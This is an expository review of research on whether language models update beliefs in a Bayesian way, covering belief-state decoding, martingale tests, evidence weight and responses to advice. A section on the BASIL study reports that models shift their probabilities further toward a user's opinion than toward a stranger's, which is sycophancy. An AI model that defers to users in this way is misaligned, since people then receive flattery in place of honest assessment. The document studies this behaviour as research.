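A language model's training text is like flips from a bag of coins, but with many more kinds of source. Ray, Riechers and Shai point out in *the geometry of nonergodic composition* that this text comes from a very diverse set of generators, including people of every sort, machines and data-collection devices. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a mixture of sources. Its internal activity had a component for each possible source, which grew or shrank with the evidence for that source in the context.

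If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations, a language model will translate the next word too, although its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. Xie and colleagues argued in 2021 that it is implicit Bayesian inference. On this account, the examples are evidence about a hidden variable, here the task, and the model's prediction averages over the possible tasks according to how well each fits the examples. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, list several other works that reached similar conclusions and then test those conclusions.

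### Beliefs decoded from a network's activity

If prediction requires tracking the source, it should be possible to find the result inside a trained network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, worked out what to look for. Their sequences come from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and produce tokens as they go. An observer who knows the rules still has to infer the current state from the tokens. The observer's credences over the hidden states are called a belief state. If η is the row of credences and T(x) is the matrix of probabilities of producing token x while moving from one state to another, then after seeing x

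new η = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

This is Bayes' rule combined with the move to the next state.

One of their examples produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point may have any of these beliefs:

| Seen so far | Next digit is the fixed 0 | Next digit is the fixed 1 | Next digit is random | Chance that it is 1 | Chance of a 1 after one more 0 |
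|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three histories give the same forecast for the next digit, but the underlying beliefs differ, as the contingent forecasts in the last column show. A network that only needed to predict the next digit correctly could ignore this difference for now and compute it from the text one step later.

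Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. They then used linear regression to fit a map from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer to the ideal observer's credences. The ideal credences form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the credences decoded from the network closely reproduced it. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled which credences went with which input, the decoded points collapsed into the middle of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the regression.

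In a second process, the third digit of each group depends on the two random digits before it. This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) far better than they matched the distances between next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that don't affect the forecast for the next token but matter for later ones. These distinctions were spread over several layers and missing from the last, where only the next token matters.

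These networks had been trained on only one process. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Balcells and colleagues found the same geometry in 2026 in ordinary open language models, although the processes were new to those models. The researchers give a language model 20,000 tokens from one of six hidden Markov models and decode the language model's belief state as it reads. Li and colleagues repeated this on base and post-trained versions of three Qwen models. The decoded beliefs had a peak R² between 0.85 and 0.99, and pushing the activity along the decoded directions changed the predictions.

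Token streams of this kind are not much like prose. For *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), researchers steered one language model through eight hidden states as it wrote, then trained another on the resulting text. The second model's activity contained a noisy version of the ideal observer's beliefs. But decoding those beliefs from a control model, which had seen the eight states as often but hadn't learned how one leads to the next, gave an R² only about 0.08 lower. Much of what the researchers decoded was therefore recognition of the current state, which is simpler than tracking a belief from one state to the next.

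Decoding a belief also doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models with up to 8 billion parameters on 75 hidden Markov models. With enough context, the predictions generally approached the Bayesian optimum. To find what produced these predictions, they replaced the network's activity from one history with its activity from another and checked whether the prediction changed to match. When the process required tracking over a long history, the belief was already decodable in the earliest layers of Qwen3-1.7B, but replacing even the full activity there didn't redirect the prediction, while replacing it in later layers did. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was easy to decode, but no replacement redirected the prediction.

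The representation with the strongest influence was a weighted summary of the last few tokens, with weights learned from the context, rather than the Bayesian belief state. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate optimal inference with a limited window, even where a longer one would reduce the loss. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* finds that the small transformers it analyses don't perform step-by-step Bayesian updating either. The first attention layer performs a constrained, parallel version of the update, and later layers refine the result.

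### Tests of coherent revision

Most evidence doesn't come with a known correct posterior. Researchers can still test whether a series of credences hangs together, because a Bayesian can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Before the first flip of a bent coin, the credence that it favours heads is 0.5. A head will raise it to 0.8 and a tail will lower it to 0.2. Each is equally likely, so the average is 0.5 again. In general,

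expected value of the next credence = current credence

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. If someone is sure that tomorrow's evidence will make them more confident, they should be more confident today.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this to derive a rule about how much beliefs should move. They measure movement by the squared change in the credence, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at certainty. If p is the current credence and q the next one, the martingale property gives

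E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)]

so expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. For the first flip, the movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which is also 0.09.

Suppose someone overreacts, multiplying or dividing the odds by 9 on each flip instead of 4. Over two flips, their expected movement is 0.216 but their uncertainty falls by only 0.162, because they keep becoming very confident and then having to retreat. For someone who underreacts, changing the odds by a factor of 2, expected movement is 0.049, which is less than the 0.061 reduction in uncertainty.

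These tests need only the credences, which makes them easy to apply but also easy to pass. A forecaster who always says 0.5 passes because there is no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. Another forecaster could ignore the coin on the table, draw a different one from an identical bag, flip that one, and report the correct Bayesian credence about it. These credences would rise and fall as often, and by as much, as those of an ideal observer of the real coin, so no test that looks only at credences can tell the two apart. The tester has to compare the credences with the evidence or with the truth, which would show, for example, that only half of the coins this forecaster is 98.5% sure favour heads actually do.

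### What researchers measured in language models

Falck and colleagues used the martingale property to test how models react to data they generate themselves. They gave each model 50 flips of a coin whose chance of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had it generate the next flips. Generated flips contain no information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't shift the forecast. With 25 generated flips, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100, failures were more frequent. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records, in which a symptom raised the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%.

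The researchers also checked how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank as the context included more flips. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference implies, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

That conclusion is strong, but only for the particular kind of Bayesian the test covers. Next-flip forecasts form a martingale only for an observer who is sure that the order of the flips doesn't matter. A model that allows that someone might be typing fake flips, or that the text might be about to change subject, could fail the test while handling all its hypotheses correctly. Small errors also accumulate. Falck and colleagues note that a model that errs with probability p at each step will err at least once in m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p at 1%, that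 is 22% for 25 steps and 63% for 100. They kept the sequences fairly short and removed outliers for this reason.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, instead tested how models respond to a single piece of evidence in words. In one of their examples, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, who might be Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and first mentions a preference for social observers. The researchers took four kinds of number from the model's token probabilities:

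- the odds between the two authors before the remark
- the odds after it
- the probability of the remark from a Shakespeare reader
- the probability of the remark from an Austen reader

By Bayes' rule, when a model sees new evidence, the change in its log odds between two hypotheses should equal the log of the ratio between the probabilities it gives that evidence under each hypothesis. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the model's actual change in log odds and the change its own probabilities imply, measured over 6,460 comparisons in ten categories. Unlike the tests on credences alone, it detects a model that ignores the evidence, because that model's odds don't change when they should.

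| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope of actual against required change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.658 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.667 | 0.390 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 |

The coefficient rose with size in all five families tested, with one exception among the GPT-2 models. But every model updated too little. If a remark is four times as likely from an Austen reader, the odds on Austen should rise fourfold, but at Llama's slope of 0.457 they would only about double. Imran and colleagues suspect this has to do with their materials, since whole remarks are much less probable than names. It is also unclear whether the probability of a string of tokens is a good measure of credence in a proposition. The test checks only whether a model's probabilities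 are consistent with each other, so a model could score high and still be quite wrong about what Austen's readers like.

Neither of these studies trained a model to update. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models that other researchers had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price. An ideal Bayesian assistant keeps a probability distribution over what the user might care about and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. One copy of Gemma 2 9B had learned to imitate this assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another had learned from the user's true choices.

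The first copy agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model agreed about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When the first copy disagreed, it usually favoured the ideal assistant's second choice. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either copy, as Bayes' rule requires.

Tsvilodub and colleagues could decode beliefs about the user's preferences from both copies, more accurately from the first. They then injected a different belief and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. The first copy responded correctly in 77% of cases, with both kinds of case weighted equally, and the second in 52%, close to chance. Feeding the decoded beliefs into the ideal assistant's formula raised agreement by only 2 percentage points for the first copy but by 9 for the second,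 so the second copy had information about the user that it didn't fully use.

This last result is a little odd, because the loss for training on true choices also rewards Bayesian forecasts of what the user will choose. A limited amount of training may extract less from the user's choices than from the ideal assistant's recommendations, because the choice in any one round is a noisy guide to what the evidence supported, while the recommendation depends only on the evidence.

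### Why the results disagree

Falck and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the older GPT-3, which seems to conflict with Imran and colleagues' finding that coherence improves with size. But GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, which Falck and colleagues suggest may explain its results. Imran and colleagues tested only base models, none with more than 15 billion parameters.

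The measures also penalise different things. A correlation is unaffected by the scale of the updates, so a model that always moved its log odds exactly 45% of the required distance would have a perfect coherence coefficient but do badly on a test that counts errors. Imran and colleagues think this is why Fluri and colleagues, who used an error measure in 2023, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A martingale test is stricter in another way, since a small bias that hardly affects one update can build up over a hundred updates.

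Together, the measurements suggest that language models usually update in the right direction but often by the wrong amount, and that training on a specific task can bring them much closer to Bayes' rule. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026, so the reported error sizes may be out of date.

### Changing a belief or evaluating a function

Sutton's complaint that the weights never change suggests an objection to calling any of this updating. A model with fixed weights is a fixed function from text to probabilities. Perhaps a model that gives 0.5 before three heads and 0.79 after them has merely received two different inputs, as a calculator does when it shows 4 for 2 + 2 and 5 for 2 + 3.

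If the objection is only that the function is fixed, it is too broad. It would also imply that Machine A, the Bayesian coin forecaster, doesn't update, but Machine A updates by Bayes' rule, which is fixed too.

A defender of the objection can reply that Machine A stores a credence, overwrites it when new evidence arrives, and starts the next calculation from the result, whereas the calculator starts from nothing each time. This makes the objection partly empirical, because it depends on whether a language model carries its belief forward or works it out again from the text.

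Transformers seem to do some of both. The activity at each token doesn't change once the network has computed it, so new evidence doesn't overwrite earlier activity. A recurrent network, an older design, has a single state that every new token modifies. Li and colleagues trained small networks of both types on hidden Markov models and replaced part of the internal belief with one from a different history. In the recurrent network, later predictions shifted almost exactly as much as Bayes' rule implies. In the transformer, the shift two tokens later was 37% to 77% of that amount, because the network partly recomputed the original belief from the tokens still in its context.

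Tsvilodub and colleagues found something similar in the first flight recommender by blocking some of the information flow between tokens. The model's agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 84% to 68% when it could only gather all the evidence at once, and to 56% when it could only pass a belief from one round to the next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied larger chat models in *Same Answer, Different Future* and likewise argue that a model recovers the evidence weight of a belief (how many observations it is worth) by rereading the text.

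A language model is somewhat like a detective with no memory who rereads the whole case file every morning. If someone adds an alibi for the main suspect, the detective names a different suspect the next day. Whether the detective has changed a belief depends on how belief is defined. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) adopts a definition of belief as an informational state, separate from any motive, that has some internal structure and can combine with other states. One of its tests is whether changing a belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it, but not unrelated ones. The detective can pass this test by also dropping the old suspect's supposed motive and accomplice. The definition doesn't require the new belief to be an edited copy of the old one.

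On a functional view, in-context updating can be a real change of belief if the new state guides whatever depends on it. The flight recommender trained on the ideal assistant's answers partly meets that condition, while the one trained on true choices shows little sign of meeting it. However, the change is easy to undo, so the objection is correct on that point. If someone deletes the three heads from the context, the forecast returns to 0.5, and the model keeps no record that it was 0.79.

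## Equal probabilities that rest on unequal evidence

Two people each give a coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads next. One has seen one head in two tosses, and the other has seen twenty heads in forty. Both began thinking every long-run rate of heads was equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives a forecast of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. The table shows how each forecast would change with more evidence.

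| Seen so far | Forecast now | After one more head | After sixteen more tosses with twelve heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 20 heads in 40 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Their current forecasts are identical, so a test of those forecasts alone can't distinguish these people. Their contingent forecasts, meaning what they would predict after further tosses, differ a great deal. The second person's belief has more evidence weight because it is worth forty observations rather than two, so new tosses change it less.

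### From Keynes to resilient credences

The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that new evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but "it will always increase its 'weight'". He thought that people could compare the weights of two arguments only in a restricted class of cases. Coin tosses are an easy case because one can count them. Keynes still relied on the distinction between probability and weight in his *General Theory*. According to *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990), he explains in a footnote there that "very uncertain" does not mean "very improbable" and refers the reader to the chapter on weight in the *Treatise*.

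Karl Popper saw a paradox here. Going from one head in two tosses to twenty in forty leaves the probability of heads at 0.5. If evidence is relevant only when it changes a probability, the extra 38 tosses were irrelevant, yet the observer obviously learned something from them. O'Donnell (1992) argued that a small addition to Keynes's definition of irrelevance avoids the paradox, so that the weight of evidence can increase while the probability stays the same.

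The word "always" is harder to defend. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* reports Jochen Runde's objection that new evidence may show that the existing evidence is more limited than people thought. For example, someone who has seen forty tosses might learn that thirty of them were of a different coin.

Later philosophers, notably Brian Skyrms, called a credence resilient if further information would change it little. A credence based on a lot of evidence is usually resilient, but a credence can also be resilient without much evidence. Someone who takes a friend's word that the coin is fair, and won't reconsider, will keep giving heads a probability of 0.5 however the tosses come out. Measuring how firmly a system holds a belief therefore doesn't show that the belief is well supported.

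People often misjudge the weight of evidence. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and the question is which side. Three heads in three tosses looks far more impressive than eighteen heads in 33, but both give a probability of 0.77 that the coin favours heads, because heads lead by three in both cases. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, in *The weighing of evidence and the determinants of confidence* (1992), called the extremeness of evidence its strength and found that people's confidence follows strength more than weight.

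### Six routes to the same forecast

In *Same Answer, Different Future* (November 2026), Li and colleagues measured evidence weight in nine open-weight language models (ones anyone can download) with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They told each model that a coin had an unknown, fixed probability of heads, then tried to give it a belief about that probability. They used six methods in all, but not every method in every model.

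| Route | What the researchers supply | Weight for an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | the tosses in order | the number of tosses |
| Summary | the number of heads and tails | the number of tosses |
| Told rate | a source's report of the probability, with the source's past accuracy | depends on the source |
| Instruction | an order to assume a certain probability | unlimited |
| Steering | a record, plus a change to the model's internal activity that pushes the forecast up or down | the number of tosses in the record |
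| Transplant | a record of 8 tosses, with activity copied from the end of a record of 64 | 64 |

They measure the resulting belief in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model assigns to heads as the next item in the sequence. The estimate is a number in the model's answer, either the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the percentage chance that the next toss is heads. An ideal observer would base all of these answers on one belief.

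In the smaller models, the estimate and the continuation often responded to different evidence. When a source gave Llama-3.1-8B a different probability, the model's estimate of the next hundred tosses moved by 99% of the difference, and its continuation moved by 1%. When records of 64 tosses differed in their proportion of heads, the continuation moved by 74% of the difference, and the estimate moved by 2%.

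To measure weight, Li and colleagues add the same new tosses to beliefs that started out different. Suppose an ideal observer has seen either 16 or 48 heads in 64 tosses, and then sees either 4 or 12 heads in 16 more. The forecasts are:

| | 4 new heads in 16 | 12 new heads in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 old heads in 64 | 0.256 | 0.354 |
| 48 old heads in 64 | 0.646 | 0.744 |

Moving down a column changes the old proportion by 0.5 and the forecast by 0.39, a ratio of 0.78. Moving across a row changes the new proportion by 0.5 and the forecast by 0.098, a ratio of 0.195. If a is the ratio for the old evidence, S is the ratio for the new evidence, and m is the number of new tosses, the weight is

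w = m × a / S

which here is 16 × 0.78 / 0.195 = 64, as it should be. A model that squeezes all its forecasts towards 0.5 shrinks a and S by the same factor, so this habit doesn't affect its weight.

### What 64 tosses were worth

The next table gives the weight of 64 tosses in each model's estimate. Every entry would be 64 for an ideal observer.

| Model | Next hundred tosses: record | Next hundred tosses: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
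|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models treated 64 tosses as if they were 20 to 53 when given a record of them, and as if they were 9 to 151 when given a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest, but the kind of mistake changed with size. A summary of 64 tosses should count eight times as much as a summary of 8. The models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave too little weight to the number of tosses and counted the larger summary at most 3.5 times as much, while Qwen3.8-27B counted it about fifteen times as much.

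In the six smaller models, which they could run themselves, Li and colleagues also compared records and summaries of 64 tosses that had produced nearly the same estimate of the next toss. After sixteen identical new tosses, the estimate based on the summary had moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record in four models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record had moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary, and in Qwen3-32B the two had moved by similar amounts. Not all of these differences reflect the weight the models gave to the original tosses. Llama gave both the record and the summary the weight of about 21 tosses, but its estimate moved further after the summary because its estimates respond less to both old and new evidence after a record.

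Layout and wording that should make no difference sometimes had a large effect on Llama's answers. Its continuation shifted almost twice as much as an ideal observer's would when sixteen new tosses appeared on a separate line, but didn't shift at all when the same tosses continued the line of the existing record. When Li and colleagues asked about the next hundred tosses, Llama never revised a rate it had been told, but when they asked about the next toss, it gave the same rate only as much weight as 54 observations.

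### Steering and counting

Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no count of the evidence behind an answer, and instead work out its weight each time from the text they reread. To test part of this, they let Llama process all 64 tosses normally but blocked it from looking back at the first 48 when it made its forecast. The forecast then followed the record about a third as closely as before, and the weight fell to 29% of its former value. Llama had processed the last 16 tosses with the earlier ones in view, but this evidently didn't leave a usable total.

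The steering experiment supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues took the average difference in internal activity between records with 75% and 25% heads, and added it once at the end of a record of sixteen tosses. In Llama and Qwen3-8B, this changed the forecast about as much as a real difference in the record would have. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% when the change came from a real difference in the record. A passage about a town library, as long as the new tosses, left the change in place, so the new evidence, not merely the extra text, had removed it.

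Qwen3.8-27B kept 34 to 61% of the change after sixteen tosses, more than the 29% it kept of a real record. This might be because three-quarters of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. But it was the only model of this design that Li and colleagues steered, and it also belongs to a newer generation than the other two. They could not install the weight itself, either by adding the average difference between long and short records or by transplanting activity. In both Llama and Qwen3.8-27B, adding the difference left the short record worth no more than about 5 tosses, while the long one was worth 17 or 21.

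Letting a model reason in writing before answering largely solved the problem. The three open models that Li and colleagues tested this way treated 64 tosses as if they were 58 to 67, whether the tosses came as a record or as a summary. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion. Their answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. Qwen3-32B once counted 26 heads in a record that had 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%.

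Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models, with a slightly different prompt and short replies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a record of 64 tosses a weight of 67 to 72, but gave a summary of that record 39 to 49. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms 58 to 64, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave both 66. Claude almost always reasoned briefly first, because users can't switch its reasoning off. Gemini rarely did, so visible reasoning doesn't explain its result, though nobody outside Google can check what its network computes before it replies. Given these results, it isn't safe to assume that the leading models share the open models' failures.

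A coin is also an unusually easy test, because a model can record all the relevant evidence by writing down two counts. Few beliefs have evidence that is so easy to record. Even a rate that the model is told comes with no count to write down, and the models reasoned about such rates using different rules. Qwen3.8-27B mostly ignored the source once it had seen some tosses, while Qwen3-32B often calculated the probability that the source was right. The experiments also cover only beliefs that came from the context or from altered activity, and a belief acquired in training might behave differently.

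The measurements themselves warrant some caution. The weight of a 64-toss record in Qwen3.8-27B's continuation rose from 15 to 27 as the number of new tosses rose from 8 to 32, although an ideal observer would give the record the same weight throughout. Before testing the three mid-sized models, Li and colleagues wrote down predictions based on the smaller ones. Their predictions that the question and the route would affect the weight held in five of six cases, but their predictions about the exact pattern held in only three of the eight cases they could check. It seems fairly safe to say that the form of the evidence matters in open models, but the direction of its effect is much harder to predict.

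### When another model disagrees

The amount of earlier evidence matters when updating a prediction about a coin because the coin's rate of heads is unknown. When the question is whether a particular claim is true and the reliability of the new evidence is known, the current credence is enough to apply Bayes' rule. Researchers can then check whether a model gives the new evidence the right weight.

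Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026). They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city and measured the models' confidence from their temperature-scaled token probabilities. Then they offered advice from a fictional second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, which they could make agree, disagree or give no answer. They either left the first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

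Gemma 3 12B, the study's main model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. With opposing advice, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, although the answer added no new information about the city.

Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. If Gemma had just been copying its earlier answer, it should also have kept wrong answers that the researchers substituted for it. On an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, it rejected those wrong answers 74.5% of the time. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the earlier answer to another model of similar size. This is hard to justify, since another model's answer should be at least as informative as a repeat of Gemma's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own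 Responses* reports a similar "ownership bias" in six open models, which assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

Gemma overreacted to disagreement. With the first answer hidden, its confidence changed on average 2.58 times as much as it should have after opposing advice, while its changes after supporting advice were close to correct, at 1.095 times the right size. For example, suppose Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7, which is a confidence of 63%. A change 2.58 times as large would lower its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers.

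An ideal observer should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's thresholds were much higher.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal observer switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the worst. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-answer question is no more useful than a coin flip, and the prompt stated that 50% was chance.

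This calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of Gemma's. But according to the prompt, both had trained on the same data, which would make their agreement less informative than the formula implies. So Gemma's response to supporting advice may also have been too strong. Its response to an adviser with chance accuracy is much harder to justify.

Still, Gemma's confidence influenced its decisions in some of the ways it should. The more confident it had been in its first answer, the less likely it was to change it, even when it could no longer see that answer. It also gave more weight to more accurate advisers. GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B also overreacted to disagreement, and both were more likely to keep answers they could see.

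### When the opinion is the user's

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may make models too deferential. This deference, usually called sycophancy, is easy to confuse with ordinary updating because a user's opinion can be real evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *BASIL*. They asked six models how likely an outcome was given some evidence, then asked again after adding that a named stranger expected the outcome, and again with the user in place of the stranger. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a particular culture.

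A model that treats opinions only as evidence should react about equally to the stranger and the user, since neither claims any special knowledge. But all six models moved further towards the user. The extra shift in log odds was 0.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 in Llama 3.2 1B. With natural logarithms, these extra shifts multiply the odds by about 1.07 and 3.2 respectively.

Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence with and without the outcome. From these numbers they calculated what the model's posterior should have been. Overall, the user's opinion had little consistent effect on the error. In GPT-4o mini, for example, the error fell by only 0.012 overall, but it rose by 0.097 where the model had already updated too far and fell by 0.104 where it hadn't updated far enough.

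Much of this is arithmetic, since raising an estimate makes it worse if it was already too high, while a modest increase improves it if it was too low. The result is useful mainly as a warning about averages. A model can end up closer to Bayes' rule because it flatters the user, and a researcher who looks only at its final error would count this as better reasoning.

Like Imran and colleagues' coherence test, this one checks only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Atwell and colleagues use "belief" to mean the probabilities a model gives and make no claim about its internal states.

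### Imperfect belief or no belief

People misweigh evidence too, which is a problem for the argument that a system that doesn't keep track of its evidence has only an answer, not a belief. Besides the errors that Griffin and Tversky found, Atwell and colleagues mention conservatism (updating too little) and base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something was to begin with). In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people relied too much on overconfident advisers, discounting their confidence by much less than they should have.

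People also favour their own choices. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants first decided which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards their earlier decision. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared language model agents with 284 people and found that some agents did better than the people despite being biased. Most people misweigh evidence and still have beliefs, so misweighing evidence does not rule out belief.

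Some of the open models have a more serious problem than bias. Someone who consistently underrates large samples still has a belief with a definite weight, which a psychologist could measure and use to predict how they would respond to the next sample. When Llama is told a rate, the weight it gives that rate depends on how its belief is tested. Under one question, new observations do not move its estimate. Under another, the rate it was told counts as much as 54 observations, and that rate has almost no effect on Llama's continuation. There is no better reason to treat one of these weights as the weight of Llama's belief than another, so it may be more accurate to say that Llama has several loosely connected estimates. People's answers also change with the wording of a question, but to a much smaller degree.

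This objection is much weaker for the strongest models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 tosses about the right weight under both questions and in both forms. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single number per case could predict much of highly capable models' statements and behavior, and that weaker models were less coherent.

Even if Claude gets the weight right only because it works the numbers out in text first, it can still have a belief. A doctor may have to look up how many patients were in a trial before deciding how much a new result should change their view of a drug, but they already have a view before they look. Relying on notes does make a belief easier to lose or corrupt, as the miscounted heads show.

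The right weight doesn't show that a system has beliefs either. A spreadsheet with one cell for heads, one for tails and the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) would score exactly 64 on Li and colleagues' test. But it lacks most of the rest of a belief's functional role, because its forecast doesn't guide any decision or combine with anything else it represents. Gemma's confidence, by contrast, helped determine whether it changed its answer, even though it misjudged its adviser badly.

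## Signals of surprise inside language models

Psycholinguists often use a language model's token probabilities to calculate the surprisal of each word in a text, because people tend to read words with high surprisal more slowly. But this calculation takes place outside the model. A transformer outputs a distribution over possible next tokens, but it doesn't receive the probability it gave to the actual next token as an input. To use that probability, the network would have to reconstruct it from its stored activity on earlier tokens.

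Surprisal also doesn't reveal how a model arrived at its prediction. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three small language models on about 3,000 sentences with a missing final word. The final probabilities from two of them, GPT-2 and Pythia, correlated at 0.92. But when the researchers extracted a provisional prediction from each layer, they found that the predictions developed gradually in Pythia and changed sharply at the last layer of GPT-2. So two models can give a word similar surprisal even if they compute their predictions differently. Surprisal also can't show whether either model registers that the word was unexpected. To find that out, researchers have to examine the network's activity after it receives the word.

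### Finding surprisal in the activity

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, did this mainly with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained open model from 2024. They were trying to explain a pattern in its output entropy, which is the average surprisal the model should expect from the next token:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on chat replies it had written itself and 1.74 on web pages. Chat replies may just be easier to predict, so G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of five post-trained models on their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models'. The base version of Llama did not have lower entropy on the post-trained version's answers than on the others. Post-trained models may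 have lower entropy on their own text because it contains few tokens to which they assign low probability, and low surprisal makes them more confident about what comes next.

To look for a representation of surprisal, the researchers recorded activity in layer 21 of the model's 80 layers as it read text. They sorted the tokens into bins by surprisal and averaged the activity in each bin. The averages formed a curve that ran from the most expected tokens to the least expected. They found similar curves for output entropy and several related quantities.

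They then measured how an unexpected token affects the next prediction. They took a fixed context, noted the entropy H, appended a single token with surprisal S, and recorded the new entropy H′. They repeated this with tokens from 20 places in the model's ranking. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The excess surprisal, S − H, is how far the token's surprisal exceeded the average implied by the model's predictions. In a hypothetical case, a is 0.2, β is zero and H is 2 nats. A token with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, so the entropy rises by 26%, to about 2.5 nats.

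The value of a was similar for the post-trained model in a chat, the same model reading web pages, and the base model reading web pages, so post-training didn't create this sensitivity. However, β was near zero on web pages but strongly negative in chats, which means that in a chat, entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

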